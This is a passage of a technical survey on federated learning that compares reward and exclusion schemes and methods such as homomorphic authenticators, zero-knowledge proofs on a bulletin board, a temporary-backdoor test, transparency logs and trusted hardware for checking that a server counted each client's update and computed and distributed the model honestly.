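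| Client | Wrong labels | Similarity to the aggregate | Share of the returned gradient set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% |
| 4 | none | 0.331 | 3.5% |
| 5 | none | 0.342 | 1.1% |

The clients apply these gradients to their own copies, so the copies drift apart as they did when a malicious server sent different gradients to two pairs of clients, but here the drift is intentional. Among clients 1 to 3, those with more wrong labels ended up with copies further from the server's model. At its average similarity, client 3 would receive about 13% of the entries for $\beta=1$, 14% for $\beta=2$ and 41% for $\beta=10$. The values between 1 and 2 that Xu and colleagues tested would therefore give this client relatively few entries.

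Accuracy differs most between clients when they hold different classes. With ten clients on MNIST and $\beta=1$, the average accuracy was 74% and the best client's was 95% when the number of classes varied between clients, compared with 96% and 97% when all had similar data. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the average with varying classes was 35% and the best 54%. The scheme can't be responsible for the whole gap, because FedAvg's was even wider on MNIST, with an average of 53% and a best of 93%. FedAvg normally gives every client the same model, but Xu and Lyu, who report the same FedAvg figures, describe them as accuracies of the participants' final local models, so they probably include some training on each client's own data.

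These papers measure fairness by the correlation between the accuracy that clients reach alone and the accuracy of the models they receive. The correlation doesn't measure how unequal the rewards are. If three clients contribute 1, 2 and 10, it is exactly 1 whether they receive rewards of 2, 4 and 20 or models with accuracies of 90.1%, 90.2% and 91.0%.

*CoRe-Fed* (2026) gives more weight in aggregation to clients whose data representations align with the global model and to those that have taken part less often. Unlike some other schemes, it does not degrade the model itself.

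### When the agreed rule excludes an honest client

Similarity to the aggregate is a poor measure of quality for a client with unusual data. Suppose the four clients start at 2 with equal reputations under the rule of Xu and Lyu. Client 4's gradient points away from the others', so its similarity is $-1$. With Xu and Lyu's settings, its reputation falls below the threshold in the third round and the server removes it permanently. As with the robust aggregation rule MDA, an honest server excludes client 4 by following the rule.

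The rule can also favour attackers. Xu and Lyu ran tests with five honest clients and two, five or ten others that deliberately mislabelled one digit. In almost every case, the server eventually removed the honest clients. These clients went on training alone, so their accuracy stayed high and made the scheme look more robust than it was.

### Personalised models

Personalised federated learning gives each client a model that suits its own data. According to Rosendal and Oprescu, all clients in pFedMe and Per-FedAvg contribute to a central model before they specialise. In the example, if client 4 takes ten local steps from the shared model at 1, its model reaches about 2.95 and its loss falls from 4.5 to 0.55. Clustered federated learning instead groups clients with similar data and trains a model for each group. The two models in the example would settle at 0 and 4, and every client's loss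 would be zero. Clients 1 to 3 would get the same model as if a malicious server had excluded client 4, but client 4 would also get a model that fits its data.

### A rule, consent and a way to check

The same models can therefore result from an agreement or an attack. A difference should count as permitted only if the clients agreed to the rule in advance and can check that the server followed it.

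The agreed rule must be precise enough to determine what each client receives, as a list of exclusions is. A reputation based on the server's own validation set doesn't meet this requirement, because the server could leave out the classes that one client holds and make that client's updates look worthless. Basing the reputation on cosine similarity leaves less room for this manipulation.

Consent is less straightforward because an outbound exclusion can give client 3 a worse model without its approval. Client 3 can reasonably agree in advance to a system that allows such exclusions only if it can find out which clients have used them. Otherwise, the server could invent an exclusion and attribute it to client 2.

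The hardest part is checking that the server follows the agreement. Suppose client 3 sends a gradient of 3 and the server returns a mean of 2. The mean could come from clients 1 and 3 with gradients of 1 and 3, or from all three clients with gradients of 1, 2 and 3. Client 3 can't tell whether the server left anyone out, let alone whether client 2 asked to be left out. Under a reward scheme, a malicious server could give client 5 the reputation that client 3 deserves. Client 5 would see a gradient full of zeros, as a poor contributor should. If the server published everyone's reputation, client 5 could compare its own with the number of zeros, but the server of Xu and Lyu keeps reputations secret. Even a published reputation would be hard to check, because it depends on all the other clients' updates. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a trusted server.

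Comparing hashes doesn't help if the models are supposed to differ. After a bidirectional exclusion among three clients, all three use different models, and the five clients in the reward experiment received five different gradients. If clients aborted whenever their hashes differed, neither system could finish training. When differences are permitted, a malicious server can also send one client a model designed to reveal its data and describe it as personalised.

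Everyone who trains on a track should receive the same model for it, so clients can limit the hash comparison to their own track and sign a list of its members. This would catch a server that sent one member a different model, but not one that secretly left out a member's update. Members of a small track also have little privacy from each other. If only clients 1 and 3 contribute, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

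A reward scheme has no group of clients with identical models. The server could publish a hash of the full aggregated gradient, but a client that receives only 17% of the entries can't recompute the hash. That client would need a proof that its entries came from the published gradient and that the server calculated its share correctly. Rosendal and Oprescu leave cryptographic audits of their own exclusions to future work.

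## Proving that updates were counted and that everyone got the same result

Whether clients share one model or have agreed on exceptions, they need a way to check three separate things about the server. Correctness means that the server calculated the result properly from the updates it claims to have used. Inclusion means that it used a particular client's update. Consistency means that it sent every client the same result.

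Suppose three clients have the updates 2, 3 and 7, and the server should send all of them the sum, 12.

| What the server sends | Correctness | Inclusion of all three | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to everyone | yes | yes | yes |
| 13 to everyone, after adding 1 to the sum | no | yes | yes |
| 5 to everyone, as the sum for clients 1 and 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 12 to clients 1 and 2, nothing to client 3 | yes | yes | no |

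A proof that the server added updates correctly always refers to a particular list of clients. Suppose the server leaves out client 3, and the other clients' updates are 2 and 3. The server can give a valid proof that the sum is 5, and client 3 can't tell from that number alone that its update is missing. A server that wants to exclude a client will therefore tamper with the list rather than the arithmetic.

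### Signatures that add up

*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) uses homomorphic authenticators, a kind of signature, to prove that the server summed the updates correctly. Each client uses a secret key to compute a tag from its update. The server can add the tags together, and the total is a valid tag for the sum of the updates.

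Each client masks its update for secure aggregation and sends it with a tag made with the client's secret key. The server returns the sum and the combined tag, and every client uses the participants' public keys to check that the two match. If the true sum is 12 and the server returns 13, the check fails, because the server would need a participant's secret key to make a tag for the extra 1. The clients have to trust whoever generates the system's public parameters, although that party can go offline afterwards. They also need a public board that lists everyone's public keys, so that the server can't impersonate honest clients.

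The checks take little computing time. On a machine with 32 virtual processors, a client took 2.8 seconds to tag a million parameters and about 10 milliseconds to verify the result. The server combined the tags of 1,000 clients in 15 milliseconds. These times exclude secure aggregation. The clients must also round their parameters to a fixed number of decimal places. Rounding to four places did not reduce accuracy, but rounding to two reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79% to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

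To verify a sum, a client needs a list of who took part, so that it knows whose keys to use. If the server lists only clients 1 and 2, their sum, 5, passes the check. Client 3 can see that its name is missing, but it is in the same position as any client that the server falsely reports as disconnected. If its name is on the list and the check succeeds, it knows that the sum it received contains its update.

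Consistency depends on whether any client colludes with the server. Without collusion, the masks cancel for only one group of clients, so the server learns only one sum per round. But if client 3 colludes, it can make tags for both 7 and 70. The server can then send 12 to client 1 and 75 to client 2, and both results pass the check. The server could also choose the model it wants client 2 to have and let client 3 tag the number needed to produce it, which would allow gradient suppression again. To prevent this, the clients would also have to compare hashes of the results. The tags must also cover the round number, which the paper's simplified description leaves out. Otherwise the server could send some clients an old sum with its valid tag.

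### A public record of every submission

A client could be surer that its update was counted if the list of submissions were public before the server started its calculation. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) has clients post to a bulletin board, a public list that anyone can read and nobody can edit or delete from. The bulletin board could be a blockchain.

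What the clients post are commitments. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. To commit to $x$, a client picks a random number $o$ and publishes

$$c=xG+oH,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Nobody can work out $x$ from $c$, and the client can't later claim that it committed to a different number. Commitments also add up. The sum of the three clients' commitments is a commitment to 12, so anyone can compute it without learning the 2, the 3 or the 7.

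The server also has to show that it excluded outliers by the agreed rule, and for this it uses zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof convinces a reader that hidden numbers satisfy some relation without revealing the numbers. In each round:

1. Every client scales its update to length 1, posts a signed commitment to each parameter and to the original length, and privately gives the server the numbers behind the commitments.
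2. The server adds the scaled updates to get a reference direction $\bar w$ and compares each update $w_i$ with it.
3. It keeps the updates whose cosine similarity to $\bar w$ is at least a public threshold $\tau$ and averages them at their original lengths.
4. It publishes commitments to the average together with proofs for the comparison, the selection and the averaging, and then reveals the average to the clients.

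Square roots and divisions are expensive to prove, so the server proves an equivalent condition that avoids them:

$$\langle\bar w,w_i\rangle^2\ge\tau^2\lVert\bar w\rVert^2\quad\text{and}\quad\langle\bar w,w_i\rangle\ge0 .$$

The server then commits to a 1 for each update that meets the condition and a 0 for each one that doesn't, and multiplies each update by its 1 or 0. The proofs cover these numbers without revealing them, so readers of the board don't learn which clients the server rejected or how many.

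A verifier collects every validly signed submission that reached the board before the deadline and checks the proofs against that complete set. If the server left out one of these submissions, its proofs would be for a different set and verification would fail. Two clients that see the same board also can't accept different models, because fixed inputs and a fixed rule give only one correct result, apart from rare ties in rounding.

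In the prototype, generating and verifying the proofs took minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. Proof time and size both grow with the number of parameters times the number of clients. The commitments also take up a lot of space. Each is about 29 bytes on the prototype's 224-bit curve, so 20 clients with a million parameters each would post roughly 580 MB per round. Lesaignoux and colleagues argue that hospitals training on medical scans could accept minutes or hours of extra computation. The hospitals would also have to accept that the server sees every update unprotected, because the design doesn't include secure aggregation.

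Limiting the rule to operations that are easy to prove reduced robustness only slightly. In tests with six kinds of attack and 10% to 40% malicious clients, the method lost an average of 2.7 points of accuracy compared with training without attacks. Median aggregation lost 2.8 points, and an earlier method that is impractical to prove lost 1.8.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, also use commitments to let departing clients check that the server subtracted their recorded updates from the model. They assume that the server trains honestly, so their system doesn't prove that the updates were included in training. Some of a departing client's influence may also remain in the model, as with the deep exclusions that Rosendal and Oprescu tested.

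### An honest client that the rule rejects

The rule can be unfair even if the server proves that it followed it. Suppose three clients have the scaled update (1, 0) and a fourth, with unusual data, has (0, 1). The reference direction is (3, 1), so the first three have a similarity of 0.95 to it and the fourth has 0.32. With a threshold of 0.903, the value in the prototype's speed tests, the server rejects the fourth client, as MDA would, and can prove that it applied the rule correctly.

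One variant of the protocol sets the threshold to the average similarity. Lesaignoux and colleagues warn that splitting the clients in two could exclude up to half of them when nobody is malicious. The server can exclude even more than half. If one client's update points exactly in the reference direction and three others are spread evenly around it, each with a similarity of 0.95, the average is 0.96 and the server excludes three of the four clients. An optional test keeps every client when the similarities show no clear gap, and the server can also prove that it ran this test correctly.

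The design hides rejections from clients because an attacker who knew about them could craft updates that only just pass. As a result, an honest hospital with unusual patients can't object if its update is rejected. Inclusion means only that the server considered the hospital's update. Revealing rejections would simplify the proofs and would probably be worth the risk among ten hospitals that know each other.

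### One honest server among several

PRoVEFL, by Kasyap and colleagues, keeps the updates private from the servers while letting them apply rules such as the trimmed mean. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Each client splits its update into one piece per server, encrypts the pieces, and sends one to each server. The servers can decrypt a result only if all of them cooperate. PRoVEFL therefore needs just one honest server, which checks the others' calculations and withholds its part of the decryption if any are wrong.

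To sort the updates, the servers need to compare them. They decrypt only differences multiplied by a secret random number $r$, such as

$$d_{ij}=r(u_i-u_j),$$

whose sign shows which value is larger. (A further random term protects $r$ from clients that collude with a server.) For the check, each client publishes $h_i=g^{u_i}$ for every parameter, where $g=g_0^r$ and $g_0$ is also public. If the other server calculated $d_{ij}$ correctly, then

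$$\frac{h_i}{h_j}=g_0^{\,d_{ij}} .$$

Unlike the commitments on the bulletin board, $h_i$ contains no random term to hide $u_i$. The paper's argument that nobody can compute $u_i$ from $h_i$ holds only if $u_i$ could be any of a huge number of values. If clients round their parameters to four decimal places between −1 and 1, each parameter has only 20,001 possible values. Anyone can calculate $g^u$ for all of them and look up every client's parameters. The published version therefore needs a stronger commitment before clients can rely on it for privacy.

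In a test with 200 clients, 100,000 parameters and two servers, a simple rule that limits the size of the updates required 0.18 seconds of work and 10 MB of sent data from each client, and 2.9 seconds of work from each server. More complicated rules required far more resources. Krum, which picks the one update closest to its neighbours, required 26 GB of traffic. The paper reports the work needed for the checks only as a number of operations per parameter, which it says doesn't depend on the number of clients. But its procedure for Krum checks every pair of clients. With 200 clients there are 19,900 pairs, and each server holds 50,000 parameters, so the honest server would make about a billion checks per round unless it combined them.

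The scheme gives less assurance that every update was counted than that the result was calculated correctly. If a malicious server claims it never received client 3's piece, the honest server can see that client 3 published its $h$ values but can't tell whether the client or the other server is lying, because each piece goes to only one server. Exclusion is also normal with Krum, which discards every update except one. Kasyap and colleagues list false models sent to clients among the threats, but their checks cover the servers' calculations, not what each client receives. A client could ask every server for a hash of the result and stop if any differed.

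### A temporary backdoor as a test

Clients can also look for traces of their own updates in the new model. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) does this with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever its input contains a certain pattern. Attackers use backdoors to manipulate models, but here a client plants a harmless one and checks whether it is still present after aggregation.

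In each round, one client secretly acts as the tester. It stamps a coloured patch of 2 × 2 pixels on some of its pictures and gives them all the same wrong label, for example "bird". It trains on these pictures as well as its normal data, then multiplies the resulting update by 10 so that averaging doesn't dilute it too much. When the new model arrives, the client accepts the round if the model assigns that label to at least 70% of the stamped pictures. In the experiments, the rate stayed above 70% when the server was honest and fell to about 10% when it left the tester out. Later training erases the backdoor, and at the end each client trains its own copy a little more on clean data to remove what is left.

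The test needs no extra messages and works with secure aggregation. It took about one second per round for ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters, compared with 1,934 seconds for LightVeriFL, an older cryptographic method. The speed-up over homomorphic authenticators looks smaller, although the two teams used different hardware. Tagging takes 2.8 seconds per million parameters, so it would take about 31 seconds for the same network.

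If the server leaves out a share $\rho$ of the clients in $k$ rounds, and a random client tests each round, Qin and colleagues calculate that the chance of catching it is

$$1-(1-\rho)^k .$$

With $\rho=0.1$, this probability is 65% after 10 rounds and more than 99.99% after 100. The actual schedule gives each client one turn in every $n$ rounds, which is even better at first. If the server always excludes the same client out of ten, that client's turn comes within ten rounds.

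However, the order repeats after each cycle, and each round's tester broadcasts whether it accepts the round. If the server can see who sends these messages, it knows the whole order after one cycle. It can then include client 4 only in the one round in ten when client 4 is the tester, and no test will fail. To prevent this, the clients would have to draw a new secret order for each cycle or send their verdicts anonymously. The scheme already needs a trusted dealer or a secure shuffling protocol to set up the first order.

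Passing the test is evidence that the server included the client's update, but not that it computed the result correctly. A server that counted every update and then added a small change of its own, even a different one for each client, would probably pass because the backdoor would still work. The boosted signal is also what an attacker would send, so a rule that removes outliers might remove the tester's update.

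### Late, lost and missing updates

Of these designs, the bulletin board gives the strongest guarantee of inclusion, but only for what reaches the board before the deadline. If the malicious server runs the board, it can refuse to post client 3's commitments, close the round with two submissions and produce a valid proof for them. Client 3 can't prove that the server refused its commitments, because the board would look the same if client 3 had never sent any. The clients therefore need a board that the server doesn't control, and preferably several ways to reach it.

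The server could also claim that client 3 was late. If the server judges lateness by its own clock, nobody can disprove the claim. A better deadline is a position in the record, such as a particular block of a blockchain, because anyone can check which entries came before it. The clients should agree on the deadline in advance; otherwise the server could set it so early that clients with slow connections always miss it.

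Even an entry that arrives in time can cause a dispute, because the client has to send the numbers behind its commitments to the server privately, and the server may say that it never received them. If the rules let the server skip such entries, it has an excuse to exclude anybody, but if they require a proof for every entry on the board, the round can't finish without the numbers, and any malicious client could block training by posting commitments and sending nothing else. Lesaignoux and colleagues assume in their experiments that no client drops out, so the problem doesn't arise. Clients could solve it by encrypting the numbers with the server's public key and posting them on the board too. The server then couldn't deny having received them, and it could expose a client that posted nonsense by publishing the decrypted numbers. However, the board would have to hold considerably more data.

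### Phones that hear only from the server

A phone that communicates only with the server can't look at the board directly, so the server could show it a copy that includes its update and show everyone else a copy that doesn't. Both copies would be internally consistent and have valid proofs.

Transparency logs have the same problem. A transparency log is a public record that usually arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the hashes of all entries into a single hash. A phone can check that the log contains an entry without downloading the whole log. For a million entries, it needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. But the phone still has to know that everybody else sees the same single hash. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), detecting attacks by the log's operator requires other parties, such as independent witnesses or readers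 who compare what they see. Alternatively, trusted hardware can maintain the log.

Witnesses would suit phones because a witness doesn't need its own connection to each phone. It signs the log's current hash, and the server can pass the signature on but can't forge it. The phone only needs to have the witnesses' public keys in advance, perhaps as part of its operating system, and check that the signature belongs to the current round. The counting argument for signed lists of survivors also applies here, so if one of five witnesses is dishonest, the phone should require four signatures.

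### Trusted hardware and public logs of software

Google's system for training Gboard models combines a public log with trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it runs and shields that program from the machine's owner. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, before a phone uploads anything, it checks that the log lists both the software of the service that manages the encryption keys and the access policy, which states how the server may process the data. The policy can contain the full training program and hashes of the other software involved.

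*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) proposes a similar check for collecting statistics. The phone compares the hash of the program running in the hardware with the hash published alongside the source code. It also checks the program's settings and confirms that the hardware created the key for the encrypted connection.

These checks offer a practical kind of correctness because the phone can confirm which program will do the calculation, and outsiders can read that program. The phone doesn't verify the calculation itself, so this relies on the hardware being secure, somebody reading the code, and the log being complete. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* points out that the surrounding system must ensure that all relevant events reach the log that users inspect.

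Trusted hardware doesn't guarantee that every update is counted, because the operator can still withhold updates from it, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. The program running on the hardware could sign a list of the updates it received, which would let a client see that its own was missing. The client again wouldn't know whether the server or the network was to blame.

### When the server refuses to continue

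These checks can stop clients from accepting a bad result, but they can't force the server to produce a good one. When a check fails with homomorphic authenticators, the clients discard the round and the protocol halts. In PRoVEFL, the honest server withholds its part of the decryption. Since every server has to take part, a single malicious server can also stop the training.

Stopping is better than accepting a bad model, because the clients keep the last model they verified and can look for another server. But a server can bias the result by choosing which rounds to interrupt. Suppose four clients have identical data, the right answer is 0, and each gradient contains random noise of +1 or −1. If the server sees from the sum that the average noise is positive, it claims a technical fault and repeats the round with new random batches. This happens in 5 out of 16 rounds on average. In the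 completed rounds, the average noise is $-3/11$, so the model settles at 0.27 instead of 0. Every completed round includes every client and passes every check. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the server needs only the sum. To notice it, the clients would have to record failed rounds too and ask why almost a third of all rounds failed.

The server can use the same excuse to exclude client 3, by abandoning every round that client 3 joins and completing only the rounds it didn't invite client 3 to. The proofs for the completed rounds are valid because they cover only the clients that took part. Verifiable client selection makes this harder.

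The consequences of detection also depend on whether a client can convince others. The proofs on a bulletin board are public, so a court or an auditor could verify them years later. A client that receives a wrong sum with an invalid tag can show them to others, but the server can deny having sent them unless it signed the message. The backdoor test gives the weakest evidence. A client can show that the model doesn't recognise its stamped pictures but can't prove that it planted the backdoor, so a dishonest client could accuse an honest server.

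The table compares the designs as published, without the additional measures suggested above.

| Design | Correctness | Inclusion | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic authenticators, Bottoni and colleagues | Yes, for the clients on the list | Clients on the list can check their own; the server can leave clients off it | Only if no client colludes with the server |
| Bulletin board and proofs, Lesaignoux and colleagues | Yes, including the outlier rule | Yes, for updates on the board by the deadline, but the rule may reject them | Yes, if everyone sees the same board |
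| Several servers, Kasyap and colleagues | Yes, for the calculations that an honest server checks | Uncertain if a server denies receiving its piece | No check described |
| Temporary backdoor, Qin and colleagues | No | Strong evidence for the tester, while the order stays secret | No |
| Trusted hardware and a software log, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* | Yes, if the hardware is secure and outsiders read the program | No | Clients can check the program but not each other's models |
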